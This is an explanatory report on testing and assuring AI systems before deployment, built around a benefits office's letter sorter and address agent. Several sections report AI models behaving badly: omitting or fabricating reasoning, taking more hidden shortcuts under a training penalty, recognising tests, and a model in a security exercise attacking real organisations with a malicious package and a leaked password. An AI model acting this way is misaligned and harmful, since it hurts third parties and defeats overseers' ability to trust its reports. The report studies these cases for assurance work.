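Faulty answer keys distorted some measures more than others. Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks raised accuracy considerably. It also improved predictability (which combines calibration and discrimination) and safety scores for almost every agent. A wrong key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, presumably because an agent that gives the same right answer five times still looks consistent when the key marks all five wrong.

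The researchers corrected mistakes in their own study. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains that the original consistency formula gave a task zero unless every run had the same result. This affected the first published range of 30% to 75%, and the corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. Missing software had also made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet, which would have looked like a weakness in the models.

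In late November 2026 the dashboard still covered the same 15 models, none newer than May, so it is no guide to the latest ones. Its results do show why the measures need to be read together. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80% of tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than guessing. The least accurate succeeded on 17% but scored 0.80 for consistency, largely, it seems, because it failed many tasks on every run.

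Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks they used cover only a narrow range of real work, and that they tried only one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. Different scaffolds might give quite different results. The choice of measures was partly subjective, and a language model judged safety. Running agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

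The office can use the method without relying on the scores. It could run 100 address letters five times each on a copy of the case system, so that no real record changes, then repeat the runs with reworded letters and new date formats. It should also make the case search time out occasionally, to check that the agent doesn't treat an error as proof that the claimant doesn't exist. Caseworkers have to label each letter only once, because code can check every later run against that label.

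### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do, so separate reliability measures are useful. Rabanser and colleagues accept that these measures would be redundant for a model that always succeeds, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

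For consistency, the objection becomes strong well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent that averages 99% accuracy must score at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)² = 0.96 on the consistency formula, and its pass^8 must be at least 92%. At 80% accuracy, the minimum consistency score is only 0.36. The six most accurate agents on the dashboard also have the six highest overall reliability scores, which gives the objection some further support.

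A system that is accurate under one set of conditions may not be robust to others. If the office's test set is a random sample of real letters, it already includes the varied ways people announce a move. It won't include next year's change to the case system or a search tool that fails under heavy load, so the office has to test those separately.

In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before reliability stopped being a concern. With 12,000 address changes a year, that means between 12 errors a year and one every eight years. They doubt that LLM agents are on course for this, but say they could be wrong. Reliability was improving more slowly than accuracy, yet a straight line through their reliability results would reach 100% in three years.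 They expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

### Side effects the agent cannot see

A trace records what the agent did, but not necessarily what other software did in response. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. It runs on ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. The benchmark's copy has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows (here, automatic processes that start when certain data change), none of which the agent can see.

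In one example, an employee has three devices and the agent assigns her a fourth, which her security clearance allows. A hidden workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three devices. This triggers another workflow, which takes away any device above her new level. The agent, which has received only a success message, then assigns her another device that she is no longer cleared for.

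In most of the benchmark's 234 tasks, a model has to predict the effects of an action, work out which action caused a change, or spot a broken constraint. In the other 50, the agent has to complete a job of about 13 steps without breaking a constraint. Gupta and colleagues ran these 50 tasks twice, once with ordinary tool responses and once with a log of every change to the database.

| Model | Completed | Completed with no constraint broken | Completed, with log | Completed with no constraint broken, with log |
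|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Without the log, Sonnet completed 16 of the 50 tasks but broke a constraint in 14 of them. A test that checked only for completion would have passed all 16. The log helped a great deal, but it doubled Sonnet's cost to $3.60 a task, and Sonnet still broke a constraint in about half of the tasks it completed. The models were also poor at predicting side effects on their own.

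The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so each one counts for two percentage points and small differences between models mean little. It covers a single business system, and its designers chose tasks that depend on hidden effects, so failures should be less common in ordinary work. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a more capable model can't know about an automatic process if nobody has described the process to it and it can't see the effects.

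The benefits office could easily have such a process. Suppose its case system posts a notice to both partners on a joint claim whenever an address changes. A woman who has left a violent partner writes in with her new address, and nobody has yet put a safety marker on her case. The agent follows all five steps correctly, and the case system sends her new address to that partner. Removing the agent's permission to send letters would not prevent this, because the case system sends the notice.

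To find such effects, the office should compare everything in its copy of the case system before and after each test, including the queue of outgoing post. The testers need to see this information, but the agent doesn't need it in daily use. When the testers find the notice, they should change the case system so that it holds notices on joint claims until a caseworker has read the letter.

### Trying every possible state

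When the number of possible situations is small, a tester can try them all. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this with *model checking*, which examines every state a system can reach. The software describes the current state to the LLM, asks for an action, and determines which states could follow. It repeats this until it finds no new states, then calculates the exact probability of an unsafe event.

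The tests covered five small open models and three toy tasks. In one task, the model must cross a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid, where it often slips sideways. Four of the models fell through the ice with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional program that had learned by trial and error. The fifth, Mistral, never fell in, but it could never reach the goal either, because it could reach only four squares and the shortest route passes through seven. The check proved that Mistral was safe, but a model can pass it without being able to complete the task.

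The completed checks covered between 4 and 691 states. Checking the model DeepSeek-R1 1.5B on 17 states of the frozen lake took over four hours, and checking it on a simple stock-market game hit a five-hour limit. The method also requires a complete mathematical description of the environment, a model with no memory of earlier steps, and fixed random seeds so that the same input always gives the same output.

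An office can meet these conditions only for a narrow decision. Suppose the model no longer uses the letter to decide whether to update an address, and is given only four facts: whether the identity check passed, failed or was unclear; whether the claim is single or joint; whether there is a safety marker; and whether the address is complete. The office can test all 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. If the outputs are repeatable, this proves how that version of the model treats each combination with those exact instructions, but not that the four facts match the letter.

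With a hosted model whose outputs vary, the office would need 299 runs without a failure for each of the 24 combinations, or 7,176 runs in all, to support a claim that each combination's failure rate is below 1%. Code could easily grade these runs, but with only 24 cases, replacing the model with a fixed rule would be simpler.

### Tests with people

A language model plays the customers in τ-bench, and real people behave less predictably. NIST (2025) tested systems with human users in a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). In the pilot's report, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe seven applications submitted by five organisations. Each application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around someone's diet, or help plan a trip. The television task stood in for protecting private information.

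NIST tested the applications at three levels. *Model testing* used a fixed list of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people used it as they normally would, for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire. Both revealing forbidden information and withholding permitted information counted as violations, so an application couldn't pass by refusing to answer. Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations.

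NIST published example risk scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The meal planner scored 6.30 with the fixed prompts and 2.80 with ordinary users. The television application scored higher with ordinary users (4.29) than with the fixed prompts (2.29). These examples show that a fixed list of prompts can miss problems that ordinary users run into, but three are too few to establish a general pattern.

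Users and annotators also disagreed. In field testing, the travel planner's risk score was 1.67 based on users' answers and 3.06 based on annotators' judgements. The television application scored 5.00 based on users' answers and 3.58 based on annotators' judgements. This is probably because users notice when an ending has been spoiled but may not realise that a recommended bus doesn't exist.

In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations. The benefits office could start with a few dozen volunteers, including people who find writing difficult, and ask each to write a letter reporting a made-up change of address. Other volunteers could try to redirect somebody else's post. The office should ask the first group whether the confirmation letters they received were correct and clear. Caseworkers should check the same letters, because a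 claimant may not notice a wrong digit in her new postcode.

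## What the model's explanations and internals can show

Testing can show how often the letter sorter is wrong on letters like those in the test, but not why the model flagged a particular letter. If the office knew how the model decides, it could infer how the model would handle letters the office has never tried. The easiest way to find out how the model decides is to ask it.

### The model's own account

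In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One adds rough values, something near 36 and something near 60, to estimate that the answer is near 92. The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

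The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the addition in that same conversation, they found the same two calculations as before.

The model learned to add through whatever weight adjustments produced correct totals, but it learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe their working. Neither process required the explanation to match the calculation. Anthropic compares this to people, who also don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

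An office that asks the sorter why it sent a letter to Payments will therefore get the kind of reason a caseworker might write, which may not be what produced the label. But the office can test the reason. Suppose the stated reason for flagging a letter is an eviction date. The office deletes the date and runs the letter again, several times if the results vary. The date wasn't necessary if the letter is still flagged. If the flag disappears, the date mattered, although the office still doesn't know how the model used it. Repeating this on a hundred letters would show how often the stated reasons make a difference, and the office needs no special access to the model.

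### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their working before they answer. This *written reasoning* (also called chain of thought) is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model's later tokens depend on it. It can still leave out what drove the answer. Researchers measure this by planting hints:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer.
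2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Some answers switch by chance, so the researchers also need to know how often. Suppose the office takes 500 letters that the sorter sends to Appeals and adds a line to each saying that the payments desk scanned it. The sorter now sends 60 to Payments, but 10 would have gone there on a second run without the line. The line therefore changed about 50 results. If the reasoning mentions the line in 15 of the 60 cases, it does so in at most 30% of the cases where the line changed the result.

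Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such experiments in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous position paper on when to authorise the use of AI, cites the experiments as a reason not to assume that written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer. Both models are now old. A model can also follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it probably has to write out more of its working when a task is too long to do without it. The experiments show that models can leave out a decisive influence, but not how often they do so in ordinary office work.

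A model can also fabricate its written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a question that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model could not calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, when it is about 0.76. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working changed to match. When they asked for the square root of 64, which the model can calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user had suggested.

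A claimant's letter could have the same effect on the drafting system. If the claimant writes that the office owes her £412, the model may produce a tidy calculation that ends at £412. A caseworker may find the working convincing, so the office should have ordinary code calculate the amount.

#### The Gemini 4 Argon finding

An accident at Google showed how training can make these omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

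During training, the model's reasoning used words related to shortcuts 61% less often. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have thought it was reducing shortcuts.

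In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from a single small run. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A deployer that trains its own copy of a model should also avoid such penalties.

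Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Some reasoning may not be written down at all. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

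The office should still read the model's written reasoning where the provider shows it. A line such as "the identity check failed but I will continue" is a good reason to stop the address agent and investigate. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence that the check passed, and the trace of tool calls is a better place to look.

### Reading the numbers inside

While a model processes a letter, it calculates many intermediate values, called *activations*, which differ from letter to letter even though the model's weights stay the same. Interpretability researchers try to find out what the activations represent and which of them affect the answer.

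#### Probes

A *probe* is a small statistical model that looks for one piece of information in the activations. To build one for urgency, the office would take letters that caseworkers have already labelled, run each through the model, and save the activations at one point, perhaps 4,000 numbers per letter. It would then fit this formula to the labels:

P(urgent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weightings, and *b* is a constant. The term *w*·*x* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weighting. If *w*·*x* + *b* is 2, the probe gives the letter an 88% chance of being urgent. The office would check the probe on letters it had not used for fitting.

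An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about urgency, but the model may not use that information when it sets the flag. To find out, a researcher changes the activations so that the probe no longer detects urgency, then lets the model finish. If the model still flags the letter, it must have relied on something else.

The gap between the information in a model's internals and what its output reflects can be large. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a 2026 study of a model in a clinical setting, in which Basu and colleagues found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well they could detect hazards from the model's internals and how well its output reflected them. The methods they tried could not correct the model's errors, even though its internals contained the information.

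#### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its labels describe, but a *sparse autoencoder* searches for concepts without using labels. It is needed because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. They probably do so because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations. They then train a second, simpler network to turn each list of activations into a much longer list of *features*, most of them zero, and to rebuild the original list from those features. Training reduces this quantity:

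‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations *x̂*. The second adds up the features *f*ᵢ, which penalizes the network for each feature it uses. With a larger λ, the network uses fewer features but reconstructs the activations less accurately.

A letter might activate a few dozen features. To find out what one of them represents, a researcher reads the texts in which it is most active. If they are all about losing a home, the researcher labels the feature "eviction". The label is a guess until someone tests it by turning the feature up or down and checking whether the output changes as expected.

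Sparse autoencoder features don't explain the parts of a model's activations that they fail to reconstruct. They are also not very good for controlling the model. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites benchmarks by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which ordinary instructions and further training changed a model's behaviour more effectively than sparse autoencoders did.

#### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of those connections for a single input and a single output token. This is the method that uncovered the two calculations behind 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues build a graph in five stages:

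1. They train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features.
2. They run one prompt through it. They copy from the original model the pattern of *attention*, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and add terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the minor contributions and group related features by hand.
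5. They change the same features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

The researchers gave the model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. The graph suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also took a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the step through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. That result would be hard to explain if the Texas features played no part.

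A medical example is closer to office work. The researchers gave the model a prompt describing a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked for one more symptom to check. It answered visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits the gallbladder problem the model had also represented.

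These examples are successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, which leaves out a large part of the explanation. In the cosine example, the graph shows how the model used the user's answer but not why it attended to that answer.

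The tools may have improved since 2025, but nobody has produced a comparable account of a whole office task. In 2026, Anthropic used its methods to investigate serious failures by its own models. It had all the weights and some of the world's leading specialists, but it described the evidence from the models' internals as weak.

#### What a deployer can use

| Method | Through a hosted service | With the weights |
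|---|---|---|
| Asking for a reason, then removing it and running the letter again | Yes | Yes |
| Planted hints | The effect on answers, yes. The effect on reasoning, only if the provider shows it in full | Yes |
| Probes | Only if the provider runs them | Yes, with a few thousand labelled letters |
| Sparse autoencoders | Only if the provider runs them | Yes, but training one is expensive unless somebody has published one for the same model |
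| Attribution graphs | Only if the provider runs them | Yes, with specialist staff |

Providers often show customers only a summary of the model's written reasoning, which can leave out the line that mattered. Deployers that run an open model on their own computers can read the full reasoning. The most practical use of a model's internals is probably a probe that rates each letter's urgency separately and sends the letter to a caseworker when its rating differs from the sorter's. As with any other check, the office would have to measure how many urgent letters the probe catches that the sorter missed. It should not assume that a probe's results on an open model apply to a different, hosted one.

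### Models that recognise a test

All evidence from testing depends on the model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a 2025 experiment in which Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

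A model that can recognise a test when someone asks may not do so unprompted, and may not behave differently if it does. But a small amount of this could distort a result badly. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the test cases and makes no mistakes on those. If its miss rate in real use is *p*, the test will measure

(1 − *r*) × *p*

The model missed none of the office's 299 urgent letters, which supported a limit of 1%. If it recognised half of them, the same result would support a limit of 2%, and if it recognised 90%, a limit of 10%. The office can't correct for this because it doesn't know *r*, and adding more letters of the same kind would not help.

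The letter sorter is not very exposed to this problem because its test set consists of real letters in the usual format, so little distinguishes a test from normal work. The address agent is more exposed because its tests run on a copy of the case system. If that copy holds forty cases, all opened on the same day by claimants with names like Test Person 12, the agent has plenty of clues that it is being tested. The office should make the copy resemble the real system in size, age and untidiness.

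#### Simulations that were real

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake, or at least wrote as if they had. Anthropic ran security exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The models were told the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported in July that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident in runs that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

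In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements as evidence that its models had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, the company withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

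The company had by then examined the runs in several ways:

- It restarted Mythos 5 partway through the run with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- It showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier steps. They were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.
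- It asked the model afterwards about possible harm. The answers were inconsistent, and the model admitted more when told that no outside observer would see them.
- It analysed the activations, which "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

The most informative of these was an ordinary test, editing the input and running the model again. A deployer can do much the same with a hosted model by changing a letter or a tool's response. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in favour of carrying on, and had been reckless. The model's reasoning also misled one of the company's automatic monitors into treating the setting as simulated.

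The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. The model stopped once it realised its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns started from earlier points.

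These results came from models that Anthropic had told to break into something, with the safeguards its products normally include switched off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and nobody will ask the address agent to attack a computer. It is still relevant to the benefits office that Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of the behaviour. That testing had never included an exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no solution within the permitted area.

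Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the experiment can't show what they would do if they believed the setting was real.

In a separate exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training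 or because they recognised the test. More tests of the same kind would not settle this, because the models would do well under either explanation.

Given these incidents, the benefits office should confirm before the first test that the copy the address agent works on cannot reach the real case records, the payment system or the outgoing post. Telling the agent that it is working on a copy is not enough, because the copy may still be connected to any of these.

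### Does assurance require access to the internals?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testing a model from the outside is not enough, and that auditors also need its weights and activations. With these they can search for weaknesses more effectively, inspect the model's mechanisms, and train a copy to bring out hidden abilities. The recognition problem strengthens this argument. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every behavioural test it passes could be misleading, but its activations might still reveal that it recognised the test.

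An experiment described by Lindsey and colleagues gives the idea some support. Researchers trained a model to exploit the known biases of an automatic grader, such as a liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and not to disclose this when asked. But one feature that represented the grader's biases was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried, and in only one of those prompts when they removed the chat format. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model would not know.

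*The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that evidence from a model's internals is valuable but argues that it should not be a condition for using a system. It argues that permission should apply to a particular use, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In an experiment it cites, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex problem those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A general understanding of the model would not tell a deployer whether AI would help or hurt on its own task. The paper proposes conditions that do not depend on explaining the model, including independent checks, a named responsible party, a way for people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system.

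The paper concedes that inspecting a model's internals is probably the most direct way to check for hidden aims. But it argues that understanding a model does not give control over it, citing the 53-point gap in the clinical study. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a probe that detects a hazard missing from the model's answer could still be used to refer the case to a doctor, even if it can't correct the answer. For an office that wants to know which letters need a second reading, the same result is a reason to want access to the internals.

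#### Medicines

The paper's broader point is that institutions have long authorised things they only partly understand. Drug approval is a natural test of this claim, since regulators rely largely on trials that measure what happens to patients.

Manufacturers sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies because nobody had tested it properly in pregnancy. Experiments on pregnant rabbits reproduced the defects in the early 1960s, but scientists did not identify the drug's main target in the body until 2010. Better-chosen tests would have prevented the disaster about half a century before an explanation could have. This supports the paper and the office's effort to include handwritten letters and letters in poor English in its test set.

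The comparison is weaker in other ways. A chemist can confirm that this year's tablets contain the same compound as those in the trial, but a customer of a hosted model may not learn that it has changed. Patients' bodies also vary far less than the letters people write. Trials hide who is getting the drug because patients and doctors change their behaviour if they know, but the drug itself acts the same way in or out of a trial. A model may behave differently when its input resembles a test.

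#### Human experts

Surgeons are a closer comparison because, like models, they can recognise a test. *The Open-Box Fallacy* points out that nobody needs a theory of how a surgeon thinks before letting her operate. A hospital relies on her training, exams, supervised practice and results, and can withdraw her right to practise. Her explanation of a decision may be no more accurate than a model's explanation of how it adds numbers.

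But an exam is better evidence about a person than about a model. People's abilities tend to go together in familiar ways, so a surgeon who can repair a heart valve can also count the swabs. Language models, however, could recognise letters but not count them reliably, according to a 2024 finding the paper cites. A surgeon's mistakes also affect only her own patients, whereas a fault in the letter sorter could affect every similar letter in the country if other offices used the same model. The paper places responsibility on a named deployer because a model, unlike a surgeon, can't lose a licence or an income.

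These institutions also work less well than the comparison suggests. The paper cites a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. The documents for only 62 of them (9%) included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider, subject to some cautions, scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending. Researchers later compared its predictions with what happened, without seeing inside the program, and found that it predicted no better than a model with two pieces of information, or than groups of people with no legal training. The court could have asked for the same comparison before allowing the scores.

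For the letter sorter, *The Open-Box Fallacy* makes the stronger argument, because a caseworker can establish within minutes whether a letter was urgent, the letters in the test are real, and the sorter has no power to act on its own. The case for access to the internals is much stronger for a system that acts over many steps, might recognise its tests, and could cause serious harm through a rare failure. Such a system needs evidence that neither behavioural tests nor current interpretability can supply. Its deployer should therefore reduce what the system is allowed to do until the deployer can detect and tolerate the remaining failures.

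## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to go live

Someone at the benefits office now has to use the test results to decide whether to approve the letter sorter, approve it with conditions, or refuse it, but the results may not be conclusive. Suppose the office runs 1,000 random letters through the sorter to check that it sends no more than 3% to the wrong queue.

| Letters in the wrong queue | 95% interval for the true rate | Does the sorter meet the limit? |
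|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.8% to 2.5% | Yes |
| 25 | 1.6% to 3.7% | Unclear |
| 45 | 3.3% to 6.0% | No |

A sorter with 25 mistakes has a measured error rate of 2.5%, which is below the 3% limit, but its true rate could easily be above it. The office should therefore test more letters or approve a narrower use, rather than approve the sorter on its score alone.

The office could start with a narrower approval that covers typed letters and leaves handwritten ones to the clerks. The test of 299 urgent letters without a miss included about 254 typed and 45 handwritten, and neither group is large enough on its own to support a miss rate below 1%. For typed letters, the office needs another 45 urgent ones without a miss, which will arrive in about three working days. For handwritten letters, it needs another 254, which will take more than four months. To keep a temporary arrangement from lasting for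 years, the office should write down what evidence would lift the restriction and when the approval lapses if nobody has produced that evidence.

Refusing to go live can also cause harm. If the clerks miss 2% of urgent letters and the sorter misses 1%, each month of delay leaves four more people waiting for urgent help. The office can make this argument only if it has measured both rates.

### The evidence package

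The decision to go live also depends on evidence that error rates don't cover. Payzun and colleagues recommend compiling a *validation evidence package* of test results, expert findings, known failures and their fixes, and the plan for controlling the system after launch.

| Pillar | A question for the letter sorter |
|---|---|
| Data | Is the eviction guidance that the search step retrieves up to date? |
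| Model design | Would a smaller model or a fixed rule do the job as well? |
| Performance | What were the worst mistakes, and which groups did they affect? |
| Use and governance | Who is responsible for the sorter, and which changes require a new review? |
| IT architecture and implementation | What happens to the post if the provider's service fails on the busiest day of the year? |

Checks on data, performance and IT mostly produce measurements, while checks on design and governance mostly call for judgement. The IT checks are easy to neglect, but a letter sorter that passes every accuracy test is still unfit for use if it stalls when 3,000 letters arrive after a holiday and the provider limits requests per minute.

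Payzun and colleagues describe the pillars as independent dimensions but give no rule for combining them. The office should probably not let a strong result in one make up for a gap in another, since high accuracy does not help a claimant whose letter is stuck in a stalled system. Payzun and colleagues work for Prometeia, a consultancy with experience of validating such systems, so they have a commercial interest in thorough validation. They wrote for banks, and an office with a simple sorter could cover the five pillars in a few pages.

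### Building the argument

Even a complete evidence package may lack an argument for why the evidence justifies a launch. An *assurance case* supplies that argument by dividing one main claim about the system into smaller claims and giving the evidence for each. Industries where accidents can kill many people have used the method for decades. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that offshore operators write such a case for every installation, and Britain made it a legal requirement.

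For the letter sorter, the main claim might be that it will not cause serious harm to anyone who writes about an urgent problem. This claim depends on five smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the problems that need action the same day | Caseworkers applied it to fresh letters and mostly agreed | An emergency nobody listed, such as the loss of a carer |
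| The sorter misses at most 1 in 100 urgent letters | 299 urgent letters without a miss | Too few handwritten letters |
| Future letters will resemble the test letters | The test letters came from a whole year's post | A new benefit or a change in the rules |
| The system in use is the one the office tested | A record of the model version, instructions and settings | The provider changes the model without changing its name |
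| A caseworker will find any missed urgent letter in time | None yet | Routine letters may wait two weeks |

The claim about finding missed letters is the weakest because the office has no evidence for it. It matters because even a sorter that meets its limit can miss four urgent letters a month, which then go into the ordinary queues. If letters there wait two weeks, a tenant with seven days' notice will lose her home before anyone opens her letter.

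More testing of the sorter would help little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose staff judge the claim that a caseworker finds a missed letter in time to be 50% likely, and each of the other four claims to be 95% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁴ × 0.5, or about 41%. A much larger test that made the 1-in-100 claim 99% likely would raise this to only 42%, while making the caseworker claim 90% likely would raise it to 73%. These percentages are guesses, and the claims are not independent, but the guesses would have to change a great deal before more testing became the better choice.

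The office could strengthen the weak claim by having a clerk skim every routine letter within two days. At ten seconds a letter, this would take about 56 hours a month. The office could test whether skimming works by planting made-up urgent letters in the ordinary queues and counting how many the clerk finds.

An assurance case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had already prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, failed to check the work properly. An office that has already announced a launch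 date could easily treat its assurance case as paperwork too.

### Who should decide

US bank regulators call the kind of scrutiny the Nimrod case lacked *effective challenge*. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three agencies define it as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. The experts need enough knowledge to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

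Independent testing matters even if everyone is honest. Suppose a sorter's miss rate is exactly at the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing a fair test. If the team that built it can try five independent ways of selecting and scoring the letters and use the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In practice the five results would be correlated, so the chance would be lower. But each method might look reasonable on its own, and the team has an incentive to prefer one that lets it launch.

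At the benefits office, the team that built the sorter should write the assurance case, since it knows the system best. A statistician and a caseworker from another office could then challenge it, looking for the strongest reason not to launch. The head of the service should make the decision, because she is responsible for what happens to claimants and can overrule a project manager who has promised savings by April. The provider should supply evidence but have no part in the decision.

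Reviewers also need time. Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs who had only hours for hundreds of contract reviews could hardly have challenged anything effectively, even if they knew their subject well.

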